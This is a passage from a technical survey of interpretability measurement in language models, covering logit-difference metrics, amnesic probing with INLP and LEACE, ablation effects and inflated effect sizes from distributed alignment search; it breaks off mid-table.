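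A second experiment used the task of choosing between two names. Earlier research had found two attention heads, which are parallel components of an attention module, that make GPT-2 small less likely to choose the right name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, so a harmful head had to lower the probability of the right name by about 0.027. That probability averaged only 0.03 on the altered prompts, which left it little room to fall. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected. Using logit difference, which has no lower bound, the researchers detected both heads. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005, and they could detect neither head using probability but could still detect both using logit difference.

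Zhang and Nanda recommended logit difference and advised against probability. The largest model they tested had six billion parameters. Later work has mostly confirmed that the choice of metric matters, but it hasn't shown that any one metric is reliable.

The later studies concern circuits, subsets of a model's components that supposedly carry out a task. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran 15,840 analyses of the name task in GPT-2 small, varying seven choices such as the metric and the type of ablation. About half produced a circuit, and pairs of analyses from that half led to different conclusions 73% of the time. One of the two most common conclusions attributed the behavior to early layers, and the other to late layers. Fixing the metric reduced disagreement to 59%, while fixing any other single choice left it at 70% or more. Some of the metric's influence may come from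 a rule for choosing circuit size, which rejected 63% to 78% of the analyses under three metrics and almost none under the fourth.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size on four tasks. They checked whether each metric gave the better score to the circuit that better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts or, on one task, gave more correct answers. The worse circuit scored better in 18.0% of pairs under KL divergence, 16.4% under logit difference and 17.6% under probability difference, though it usually lost only a point or two of performance. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since a tiny shift near the threshold flips an answer and a large one elsewhere does not. Side effects of the experiment also contributed, because testing a circuit means replacing the activations outside it. When the researchers restored some of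 the original activations, the ranking reversed in 96 of 100 selected cases, a problem that changing the metric alone would not have solved.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

An intervention that raises log odds by 2 on half of the examples and lowers them by 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero, although it changes every example. A positive average can also hide effects in opposite directions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B toward 36 behaviors and measured the logit difference between the answer that showed the behavior and the one that did not. The average effect was positive for every way of constructing the steering vectors, but steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the examples. For individual behaviors, this share ranged from 3% to 50%.

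Percentages make averages harder to interpret. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined a circuit that had recovered 87% of GPT-2's logit difference on the name task. The original score divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher numbers, and some individual prompts gave values in the tens of thousands of percent. Suppose, for example, that the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.1. The averages are identical, so the circuit recovers 100% by the original method. The individual percentages are 75% and 1,100%, which average 587.5%, and the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Researchers can avoid being misled by reporting the spread of individual effects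 and the share that go in the opposite direction.

### Converting loss into training compute

A loss increase of 0.05 nats is hard to interpret, even for specialists, without something to compare it with. One option is to find how much compute it would take to train a model to the same loss as the damaged one.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million features. The resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. On the older measure, which gives 0% for setting the activations to zero and 100% for leaving them unchanged, the same SAE scored 98.2%. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. If zeroing added 10 nats, for example, a score of 98.2% would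 still leave 0.18 nats of extra loss.

The conversion relies on a scaling law, an empirical curve that relates loss L to training compute C:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are fitted constants. Solving for compute gives C = (A / (L − L∞))^(1/α). If an intervention raises the loss from L₀ to L₁, the damaged model is equivalent to one trained with this fraction of the original compute:

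((L₀ − L∞) / (L₁ − L∞))^(1/α)

If a hypothetical model has a loss of 2.0 nats, a loss floor of 1.7 and a compute scaling exponent α of 0.15, adding 0.03 nats to its loss makes it equivalent to a model trained with 53% of the compute. Adding 0.18 nats makes it equivalent to one trained with 4%. In real models, too, a small increase in loss can correspond to a much larger percentage drop in compute. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), training on repeated data raised the loss by 2% to 4%, which was equivalent to losing 19% to 33% of the compute.

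The result depends heavily on the fitted curve. If the floor in the hypothetical case were 1.5 and α stayed the same, adding 0.03 nats of loss would be equivalent to training with 68% of the compute instead of 53%. The repeated-data study fitted its curve to six points, which is barely enough for three constants. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which uses a similar conversion, fitted a curve with no floor to four small models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats such scaling laws as local descriptions whose slope can change from one range to another.

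The conversion also assumes that the comparison models had similar training data and methods, and that all the losses were measured on the same text and tokens. Comparing models that split text differently requires a common unit such as bits per byte. Even then, models with equal loss can differ in ability, because a smaller model may be slightly worse at everything while a damaged one may have lost a few abilities completely. The 10% figure therefore doesn't mean that the SAE missed 90% of what GPT-4 had learned.

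### Criteria for choosing a unit

Researchers should choose their main unit before they see the effects of the intervention. Otherwise they can try several and report the most impressive one, perhaps without realizing it. Mahale committed to an analysis plan and decision thresholds before the main run. A less formal approach is to test candidate units on the prompts first. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models distinguish living from nonliving things, compared several metrics on original and altered prompts and chose average logit difference, partly because probability compressed the differences. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing many metrics, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run. Researchers can do this and still choose a main unit in advance, as long as they report which one they chose.

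The unit should also be meaningful to someone who uses the task's results but isn't interested in activations. The owner of a review site can judge whether 50 more wrong star ratings per thousand reviews would be a problem, but can't do much with a change of 0.4 in log odds.

Finally, the unit should register changes that don't cross the decision threshold. Accuracy fails this test, and log odds often fail the previous one, so it makes sense to report a task score together with log odds. Showing how far the examples were from the threshold before the intervention also helps readers judge whether a slightly stronger intervention would have changed many answers or hardly any.

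## Removing a concept and measuring the damage

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) compared probe accuracy with the damage done by removing a property from BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides.

### Amnesic probing step by step

1. Run BERT on words with a known property, such as part of speech, and save the last layer's activations (768 numbers each).
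2. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
3. Project the activations so that the probe can no longer tell the classes apart.
4. Train a new probe on the projected activations and project again. Stop when a new probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common class.
5. Pass the projected activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. Record how many words it gets right and the KL divergence that the removal causes.

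Steps 2 to 4 are iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. If the probe's weights form a matrix W with one row per class, the projection is

h̃ = Ph, with P = I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺W

where I is the identity matrix and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which works like an inverse even when some rows are redundant. Multiplying out gives WP = 0, so the old probe now returns the same scores for every word. If W has a single row, this is the formula for ablating one direction. The final projection removes every direction that any of the probes used.

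In the first experiments, the word to be predicted was visible in the input, so BERT got 94% of words right before any removal. In the table, a negative number means accuracy rose.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Points of word accuracy lost | Points lost beyond random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels (a word's grammatical role) | 76.0% | 738 | 87.1 | 5.3 |
| Fine part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 585 | 81.8 | 44.2 |
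| Coarse part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 32.2 | 27.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation across six properties between how accurately a probe decoded a property and how much damage removing it did (p = 0.87). Removing the property that was hardest to decode did the most damage, while removing phrase boundaries, which were easier to decode, did none.

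Six properties are too few to settle the question, and the result depends on how the probes are scored. Always guessing the most common class is right 86% of the time for named entities but only 11% for dependency labels. If we measure probe accuracy as the gain over that guess, its rank correlation with damage is 0.77. Phrase boundaries are better evidence for a gap between decodability and use, because probes beat the guess by about 25 points on them, yet removing them did no harm. However, removal was harmless only in the last layer and when the word was visible. With the word hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts and ends did 0.8 and 1.5 points of damage.

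### The random-direction control

Deleting hundreds of directions harms a model whatever those directions encode. To allow for this, Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of randomly chosen directions. Removing 738 random directions cut word accuracy from 94% to 12%. Subtracting this damage, as in the last column of the table, moves dependency labels from first place to fourth and puts fine part of speech first.

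Random removal had already destroyed almost all of the model's performance, so removing dependency labels could lower the score by at most another 12 points. The subtraction therefore doesn't show that dependency labels matter little. The KL divergence has the same problem, at 8.5 for dependency labels and 8.1 for random directions. The control is informative only when random removal leaves the model mostly intact, as it did for coarse part of speech, where the values were 3.2 and 0.4.

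The 44-point effect is also unstable. It disappeared when *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment. INLP needed 765 directions for fine part of speech instead of 585, and removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at 5%, below the 15% that remained after removing the concept itself.

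### Giving the label back

A second control tests whether the damage came only from losing the property or also from losing other information. Elazar and colleagues attached a vector representing the word's true label to each projected activation and trained the word-prediction layer to use it. Restoring fine-grained part-of-speech labels raised accuracy from 12% to 93%. Restoring dependency labels raised it from 7% to only 74%, so the dependency projection must have removed other useful information too.

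Full recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the layer can learn to compensate for unrelated damage during the extra training. Attaching the labels to intact activations also raised accuracy 3 to 4 points above the original, so the labels help even when nothing has been removed.

The model's errors are more direct evidence about what the projection removed. After the projection removed coarse part of speech, BERT filled hidden positions with "rotate" where it had predicted "and", and with "final" where it had predicted "a". Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 3,982 times, up from 200 before the removal. We would expect these errors if the model had lost information about which class of word was needed.

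### Erasing a concept in one step

Many of INLP's problems come from the number of directions it removes. *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", replaces INLP's repeated training with a formula. The formula is based on a theorem that no linear probe can achieve a lower prediction loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because, for a linear probe and a convex loss, the average loss on a class is at least the loss at the class's average activation. If all the averages are the same, the probe can do no better than if it saw the same activation every time.

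The theorem also explains why INLP needs so many rounds. Suppose nouns average (1, 1) and verbs average (−1, −1), and the first probe uses only the first coordinate. Removing its direction leaves the averages at (0, 1) and (0, −1), so a second probe can still separate the classes. Removing the direction that connects the two averages moves both averages to (0, 0) in one step.

Many projections make the averages equal. LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For a concept with two classes, the formula simplifies to

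h̃ = h − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where δ is the difference between the class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The correction always moves an activation along δ. How far it moves depends on Σ, which takes account of correlations between coordinates. For 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's activations. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a probe could still beat the constant guess afterwards.

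A simpler alternative is mean projection, which removes the differences between class averages without using Σ. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection kept linear probes from detecting gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and disturbed the remaining information less. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used both methods for amnesic probing. The table gives the loss in word accuracy, in percentage points, after subtracting the random-direction control.

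| Method | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 5.3 | 44.2 | 27.7 |
| INLP, repeated | −4.1 | −9.7 | 17.3 |
| Mean projection | 14.5 | 28.5 | 7.2 |
| LEACE | 6.9 | 23.1 | 3.8 |

With mean projection and LEACE, random removal did less than half a point of damage, so the control no longer obscures the effect of removing a concept. With both methods, removing fine part of speech did the most damage and removing coarse part of speech did the least, although coarse part of speech is the easiest of the three to decode. The size of the effects differed between the methods, by a factor of two for dependency labels. The results come from single runs on one model, but they are enough to show that measured damage depends on both the concept and the removal method.

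The random-direction control still has a weakness here because it matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the change. Twelve random directions out of 768 carry about 1.6% of the activations' variance on average, while the directions that encode a concept can carry much more. In the version with hidden words, activations had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.86 after LEACE removed fine-grained part-of-speech information, compared with 0.97 after random removal (1 means the activation's direction is unchanged). Part of the remaining accuracy gap may therefore be due to LEACE changing the activations more. A fairer control would also match the size of the change.

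### Damage measured as loss

LEACE changes activations little enough that researchers can apply it at every layer, a procedure the *LEACE* paper calls concept scrubbing. They fit the formula at the first layer, pass the erased activations to the second layer, fit the formula again there, and so on. Fitting all the layers on the intact model would not work, because each erasure changes the activations that later layers receive.

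The paper scrubbed part of speech from seven language models and measured their loss in bits per byte of text (one bit is 0.69 nats). SAL is an older method that also equalizes the class averages but doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

| Model | Intact | Random removal | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
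|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B increases its loss by 1.04 bits per byte with LEACE and 2.55 with SAL, while random removal has no measurable effect. *LEACE* presents this as strong evidence that language models depend heavily on part of speech, and attributes SAL's larger effect to damage to other information.

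The comparison with token frequencies suggests that LEACE's loss deltas are inflated too. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models, including Pythia 12B, predict text worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies and ignores context. Losing part-of-speech information can't cause this by itself, so the rest of the network must be processing the altered activations incorrectly. The loss delta measures how much the erasure harms a frozen network's predictions, which can be far more than the erased information contributed to them.

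Another way to connect a concept to the loss is to leave the activations alone and ask how sensitive the loss is to them. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, did this at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models. They computed the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the loss fastest. Then they measured what share of its squared length lay in the directions used by a probe:

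π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

Here g is the gradient at one token, the sums run over many tokens, and U contains the probe's directions. In a space of d dimensions, k random directions would capture a share of k/d on average, so log₂(π / (k/d)) is the number of doublings above chance. The paper subtracts the same quantity for a probe trained on random labels and calls the result Concept Energy.

After the first few dozen training steps, Concept Energy was positive in about 90% of measurements, so the loss was usually more sensitive to concept directions than to the directions of control probes. Probe scores mostly rose and then stayed level, while Concept Energy often peaked and fell, sometimes more than once. Its first peak came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger. That ordering depends on using the first peak, because when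 Wang and colleagues instead used the point at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated, that point came first for only 4 of the 12 concepts in each model.

These results show when training puts pressure on a concept's directions, which a loss delta from a finished model can't. They don't show how much worse the model would perform without the concept, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and erasure is a large one. Wang and colleagues warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept.

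### Removing too little and removing too much

An ideal removal would delete all of the concept and nothing else. INLP and LEACE aim to remove only what a linear probe can read. Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word vectors until a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A transformer's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use what is left.

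Even the linear guarantee covers only the dataset as a whole, so a probe may still detect gender among nurses after a removal fitted to all professions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that equal class averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose that after erasure one class always scores 0, while the other scores −1 two thirds of the time and 2 one third of the time. Both classes average 0, but the first scores higher in two thirds of pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

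Removing too much is harder to avoid. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) built a setting designed to make the concept as easy as possible to isolate, and the trained probe still put weight on other features. Projecting out the probe's direction removes part of those features too. LEACE has a similar problem because it leaves every coordinate uncorrelated with the concept, which also alters coordinates that only correlate with the concept in the data. In the earlier example of formally worded harmful requests, erasing harmfulness would also change how the model represents formality.

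Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both errors. They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy" and not with "keys". They intervened on the number (singular or plural) of the subject and then used separately trained validation probes to check two things:

- Completeness is how close the validation probe's output for the subject's number comes to the goal. After a removal, the goal is an even split between singular and plural.
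- Selectivity is how little the validation probe's output changes for the other noun. (This is a different measure from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.)

Completeness and selectivity both run from 0 to 1. At its best setting on the last layer, INLP reached a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. With two classes, a completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave one answer a probability of about 83% on average. A related method, AlterRep, uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation toward the opposite grammatical number instead of deleting the number information. It reached a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. Across methods and settings, stronger interventions were more complete but less selective, so reporting only one score can make almost any method look good.

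### Activations the network never produces

Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion itself is the problem. Swapping "boy" for "boys" gives a real sentence in which the subject's number has changed, but no English sentence has a subject with no number. After a deletion, the network therefore processes an activation that no input would produce. The validation probe receives these activations too, which makes INLP's low completeness ambiguous. Some of the 83% may come from the probe making confident predictions on activations unlike those it was trained on, rather than from information that INLP missed.

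Simpler ablations can also leave the normal range, and setting a component to zero isn't necessarily neutral. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place every ablation on a scale defined by two matched prompts, such as a true statement and a false one:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value that the experimenter gives the component, and m is the midpoint between its normal values on the two prompts. Δ is the component's value on the other prompt minus its value on the current one. A λ of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the value from the other prompt.

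Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives λ = 2 × 4 / (−2) = −4, which pushes the neuron well past the 3 that a full swap would give. On the false statement, λ is +4, so the ablation exaggerates the signal for "false" instead of deleting it. Setting the neuron to its average value would be close to neutral here, but λ can still be large for pairs with a small Δ. Experimenters who report only "we ablated the neuron" don't know whether they removed, reversed or exaggerated the signal.

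### Later layers that compensate

Damage can also understate how much a model uses a component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from DeepMind while it completed factual statements. They replaced a layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the logit of the model's preferred answer. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the answer's logit, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that normally adds 1.0 to the logit would then reduce it by only about 0.3.

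When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers had apparently rebuilt the information from traces that a linear probe couldn't read. Removal nearer the output left fewer layers to rebuild it, and scores dropped by 17 to 46 points. A small loss of accuracy after an early removal is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't need the concept.

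Ahmad and colleagues dispute that the later layers respond to damage at all. On their account, those layers already oppose the signal in the intact model, and ablation only lifts that opposition. They asked four chat models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for 53% to 57% of the gap between the logits for "true" and "false". They then weakened and reversed those neurons' signal in steps, measuring what 81 directions in later layers contributed to the answer. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal, and for 52 of those it changed in the opposite direction. In Gemma 2 9B, one later neuron that opposed the signal reduced the gap by 2.1 in the intact model and increased it by 3.9 when they reversed the signal.

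If that is right, the amount of apparent compensation depends on the dose, so two ablations of the same component can give different estimates of its importance even though both "remove" it. The straight-line pattern held only within the normal range of activations and for one-word verdicts, so it may not hold for longer answers. Under either explanation, the measured damage shows how deleting a concept changes the model's performance. To learn how much the intact model uses the concept, researchers also need to measure how the later layers responded.

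## Copying states between inputs and measuring the change in log odds

Activation patching avoids one problem with deletion, because it replaces an activation with another one that the network really computes. Researchers start with two inputs that call for different answers. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, use pairs like this one:

- Base: "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is"
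- Source: "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are"

Researchers copy an activation from the source input into the model's run on the base input, at one layer and position, and measure how much this raises the log odds of "are" over "is".

### The total effect and the effect at one site

Let z be the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. A site is a place in the network where researchers copy a state, such as one layer and position. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare three effects:

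- The total effect T is the change in z when the source replaces the whole input, so T = z(source) − z(base).
- The whole-state effect G is the change in z when the source's whole state replaces the base's state at one site.
- The effect of one direction, e(d), is the change in z when only the part of the state along d comes from the source. If d has length 1, the base state h_b becomes h_b + (d·Δ)d, where Δ is the source state minus the base state.

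Suppose the log odds z are −2 on the base input and 2 on the source input, so the effect T of changing the input is 4. If copying the whole state at the subject noun raises z from −2 to −1, its effect G is 1, or 25% of T. If copying only one direction d raises z from −2 to −1.2, its effect e(d) is 0.8, or 20% of T. Tanyel and Ayvaz average the effects over all test pairs, then divide by the average T.

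The shares at different sites don't have to add up to 100%, because the same information passes through one site after another. In one example, Tanyel and Ayvaz pair the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" with a negative version that changes the adjective and the verb. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the state at either word at layer 2 produces about half of T. By layer 10, copying the state at the verb produces only 0.09 T, because most of the information has moved elsewhere.

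G equals T exactly at some sites. If researchers copy the states at every position of a layer, the rest of the network receives the same input as it would in the source run, so it gives the source's output. Copying the readout, which is the last layer's activation at the last position, has the same effect because the model computes its answer from that state alone. At other sites G is usually smaller than T, but it can be larger. In Pythia-410m, copying the adjective and verb states at layer 14 produced a G of 120% of T, apparently because the mixture of base and source states shifted the log odds more than the full source input did.

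### Learning which direction to copy

Copying a whole state transfers everything that differs between the two inputs at that site. To isolate one concept, researchers need to know which part of the state to copy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns that part:

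1. Multiply the base and source states by the same rotation matrix, which expresses them in new coordinates.
2. Replace one or more of the base's new coordinates with the source's.
3. Rotate the result back and run the rest of the network.
4. Compare the output with the answer that the copied concept should produce, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring them closer. The network's own weights stay fixed.

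With one coordinate, DAS amounts to learning the direction d in e(d). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are both "true". They wanted to know whether the network first computes whether the objects in each pair are equal. They scored the method by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the answer that the hypothesized algorithm predicts. DAS reached 100% in the first layer. Searching through groups of individual neurons reached only 60%, because the network had spread each comparison over many neurons.

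They also applied DAS to networks with random weights, which were right 50% of the time. DAS couldn't raise the interchange accuracy of small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A learned patch can therefore produce some of the behavior it is supposed to detect if the network has enough random structure to search through.

### Ranking methods by effect size or switched answers

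CausalGym has 29 tasks and scores each method by the change in z, which Arora and colleagues call the log odds-ratio. For each layer, they take the region of the sentence where the method has the largest average effect, then average over layers. They also adapt Hewitt and Liang's control tasks from probing by replacing the correct next words with arbitrary ones, such as "dog" for "he" and "give" for "she". The table gives the results for Pythia-1b.

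| Direction | Effect in log odds | Effect minus control-task effect |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference of class means | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| First principal component | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS has almost three times the effect of the probe, but a smaller effect than the probe once the control is subtracted. Arora and colleagues think DAS has much of its advantage because only DAS uses the model's outputs in training. They even found effects with DAS in an untrained model.

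*RAVEL* (2024) tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others, for example a city's language but not its continent. A version of DAS trained both to change the chosen attribute and to preserve the others did best on Llama 2 7B. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) includes tasks from RAVEL. Both benchmarks mostly count how often the patched model gives the intended answer, a measure similar to the flip rate. Copying the whole state fails on RAVEL's pairs because it changes every attribute, so a good method should score higher than copying the whole state, and that result is not suspicious.

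### How a part can exceed the whole

Copying part of a state can move the log odds further than copying all of it, which is harder to explain. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used DAS to find a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b from short movie-review templates. Copying this direction scored 109.8%, where copying the whole state scores 100%. A logistic regression probe's direction scored 71.1%. On real movie reviews, the DAS direction scored 47.0%, still the highest of any method. Tanyel and Ayvaz found a larger excess at the readout of Qwen2.5-0.5B, where copying one DAS direction on the movie-review task had an effect of 3.0 T.

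Their explanation starts from the approximation that a small change v in the state changes z by w·v, where w is the gradient of z with respect to the state. Copying the whole state adds Δ, and copying one direction adds (d·Δ)d, so

G ≈ w·Δ

e(d) ≈ (w·d)(d·Δ)

Now take a full set of perpendicular directions d₁, …, dₙ, each of length 1. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their coordinates, whichever perpendicular axes we choose, so

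G ≈ (w·d₁)(d₁·Δ) + … + (w·dₙ)(dₙ·Δ) = e(d₁) + … + e(dₙ)

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole has an effect of 2 and one part has an effect of 3, the remaining parts must have a combined effect of −1.

The remainder can lower the output without containing an opposing concept. Suppose a state has two coordinates, the network computes z = h₁ + 1.73h₂, and switching inputs raises h₁ by 2 but leaves h₂ alone. Copying the whole state raises z by 2. Suppose also that the learned direction is d = (0.87, 0.5), which lies between the direction the state moves when the input changes and the direction that changes z the most. Copying along d adds (1.5, 0.87) to the state, which raises z by 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. Copying along the perpendicular direction adds (0.5, −0.87), which changes z by 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. Half of the increase along d comes from raising h₂, which is the same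 for both inputs. Copying the perpendicular part lowers z because it lowers h₂ by the same amount.

Copying along either of the two original directions would have raised z by exactly 2. Only a mixture does better, and its advantage grows with the angle θ between them. When all pairs share the same sensitive direction, the largest possible effect of one direction is

½(1 + 1/cos θ) × G

In the example, θ is 60°, which gives 1.5 × 2 = 3. On real tasks with two possible answers, the median angle at the readout was 79.7°, which allows an effect of about 3.3 times G. The formula's prediction was typically within a few percent of the largest effect that Tanyel and Ayvaz could find.

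### Changing only the training objective

The network determines how large an effect a direction can have, but DAS chooses the direction by minimizing a loss, usually −ln p, where p is the probability of the source's answer. This loss keeps falling as p rises, so training can push the effect past T.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the readout of fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Starting from the same random directions, they trained DAS either with the usual loss or with the squared difference between each pair's effect and its T. With the usual loss, the effect was reliably above T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and each model's median effect was between 1.64 T and 3.00 T. With the squared difference, the effect was typically within 3% of T.

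An alternative explanation is that the whole state contains a second feature that counteracts the concept, and that DAS leaves this feature out. Some of CausalGym's pairs, such as "senators" and "minister", change the noun as well as its number. But when Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs that changed only the number, DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of task and model.

The size of the excess also depends on the network. In three model families, the effect of DAS as a multiple of T grew by 16% to 29% from the smallest model to the largest. Someone comparing learned effects across model sizes could mistake this growth for a change in how strongly the models use a concept.

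### Learned effects inside the network

T is the wrong reference at most sites in the network, because a single site normally passes on only part of the input's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore compared DAS with G at 18,221 sites in six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of those sites, typically by 0.14 T. In the movie review, copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 had an effect of 0.09 T, while copying the DAS direction had an effect of 0.86 T.

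Much of this excess depended on attention. A learned direction can make later positions attend more to the patched word, even when copying the whole state would not. To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention weights at their values from the base run. The DAS effect at the verb fell from 0.86 T to 0.09 T. Across all sites, freezing attention removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the whole-state effect.

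Changing the objective had a similar result inside the network. When the target of the squared error was T, the effect was typically 0.09 T above G, almost as far above as with the usual loss. When the target was the site's own G, the effect ended up close to G. Training unsurprisingly reaches its target, so the size of a learned effect can't serve as an independent measure of what the network does at that site. The excess can also occur without training. Outside the name task, the difference of class means had 0.88 times the whole-state effect, and the direction halfway between it and the average gradient had 2.11 times, both summed over sites.

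### The published results again

On CausalGym, the published DAS scores are typically two to three times those for copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code had swapped the base and source positions, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. Correcting the error brought probes and differences of means close to the whole-state score, but DAS stayed above it on all 19 tasks at each of the five model sizes they reran. They then measured the effect of copying the whole state at the sites where DAS did best, and it was about the same as at the best whole-state sites. The lead of DAS therefore came almost entirely from larger effects at the same sites, rather than from a better choice of sites.

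Whole-state patching supported one of CausalGym's conclusions about location. Arora and colleagues had used DAS to trace how Pythia-1b carries the information in "no" through a sentence to the point where it predicts "any", and patching whole states had its largest effects along the same path. However, DAS also had effects at "no" in later layers, where copying the whole state did almost nothing.

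The 109.8% sentiment result is weak evidence that the effect exceeds 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the original code on Pythia-1.4b with three random starts, they got 114.7%, with a 95% range of 85.0% to 137.4%. This range includes 100%, so the excess in that experiment could be noise. The case for inflated effects depends on the much larger set of readout experiments.

Counting switched answers can hide an excess, but it doesn't always. In about half of the readout cases where DAS exceeded T, the patched model preferred the source's answer to the base's significantly more often than the unpatched model did when given the source input. A researcher who saw only the higher accuracy could easily mistake it for better localization.

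### A check to report with a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps:

1. Measure the whole-state effect at the same site, both alone and together with one other region of the same layer. Use whichever setting gives the site the larger effect, and report an uncertainty interval.
2. Divide the learned effect by this whole-state effect. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
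3. If the whole-state effect isn't reliably above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention frozen. The check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients. The table gives examples from Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first four come from the movie review and the last from a sentence about a doctor and a vaccination.

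| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | Learned effect, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
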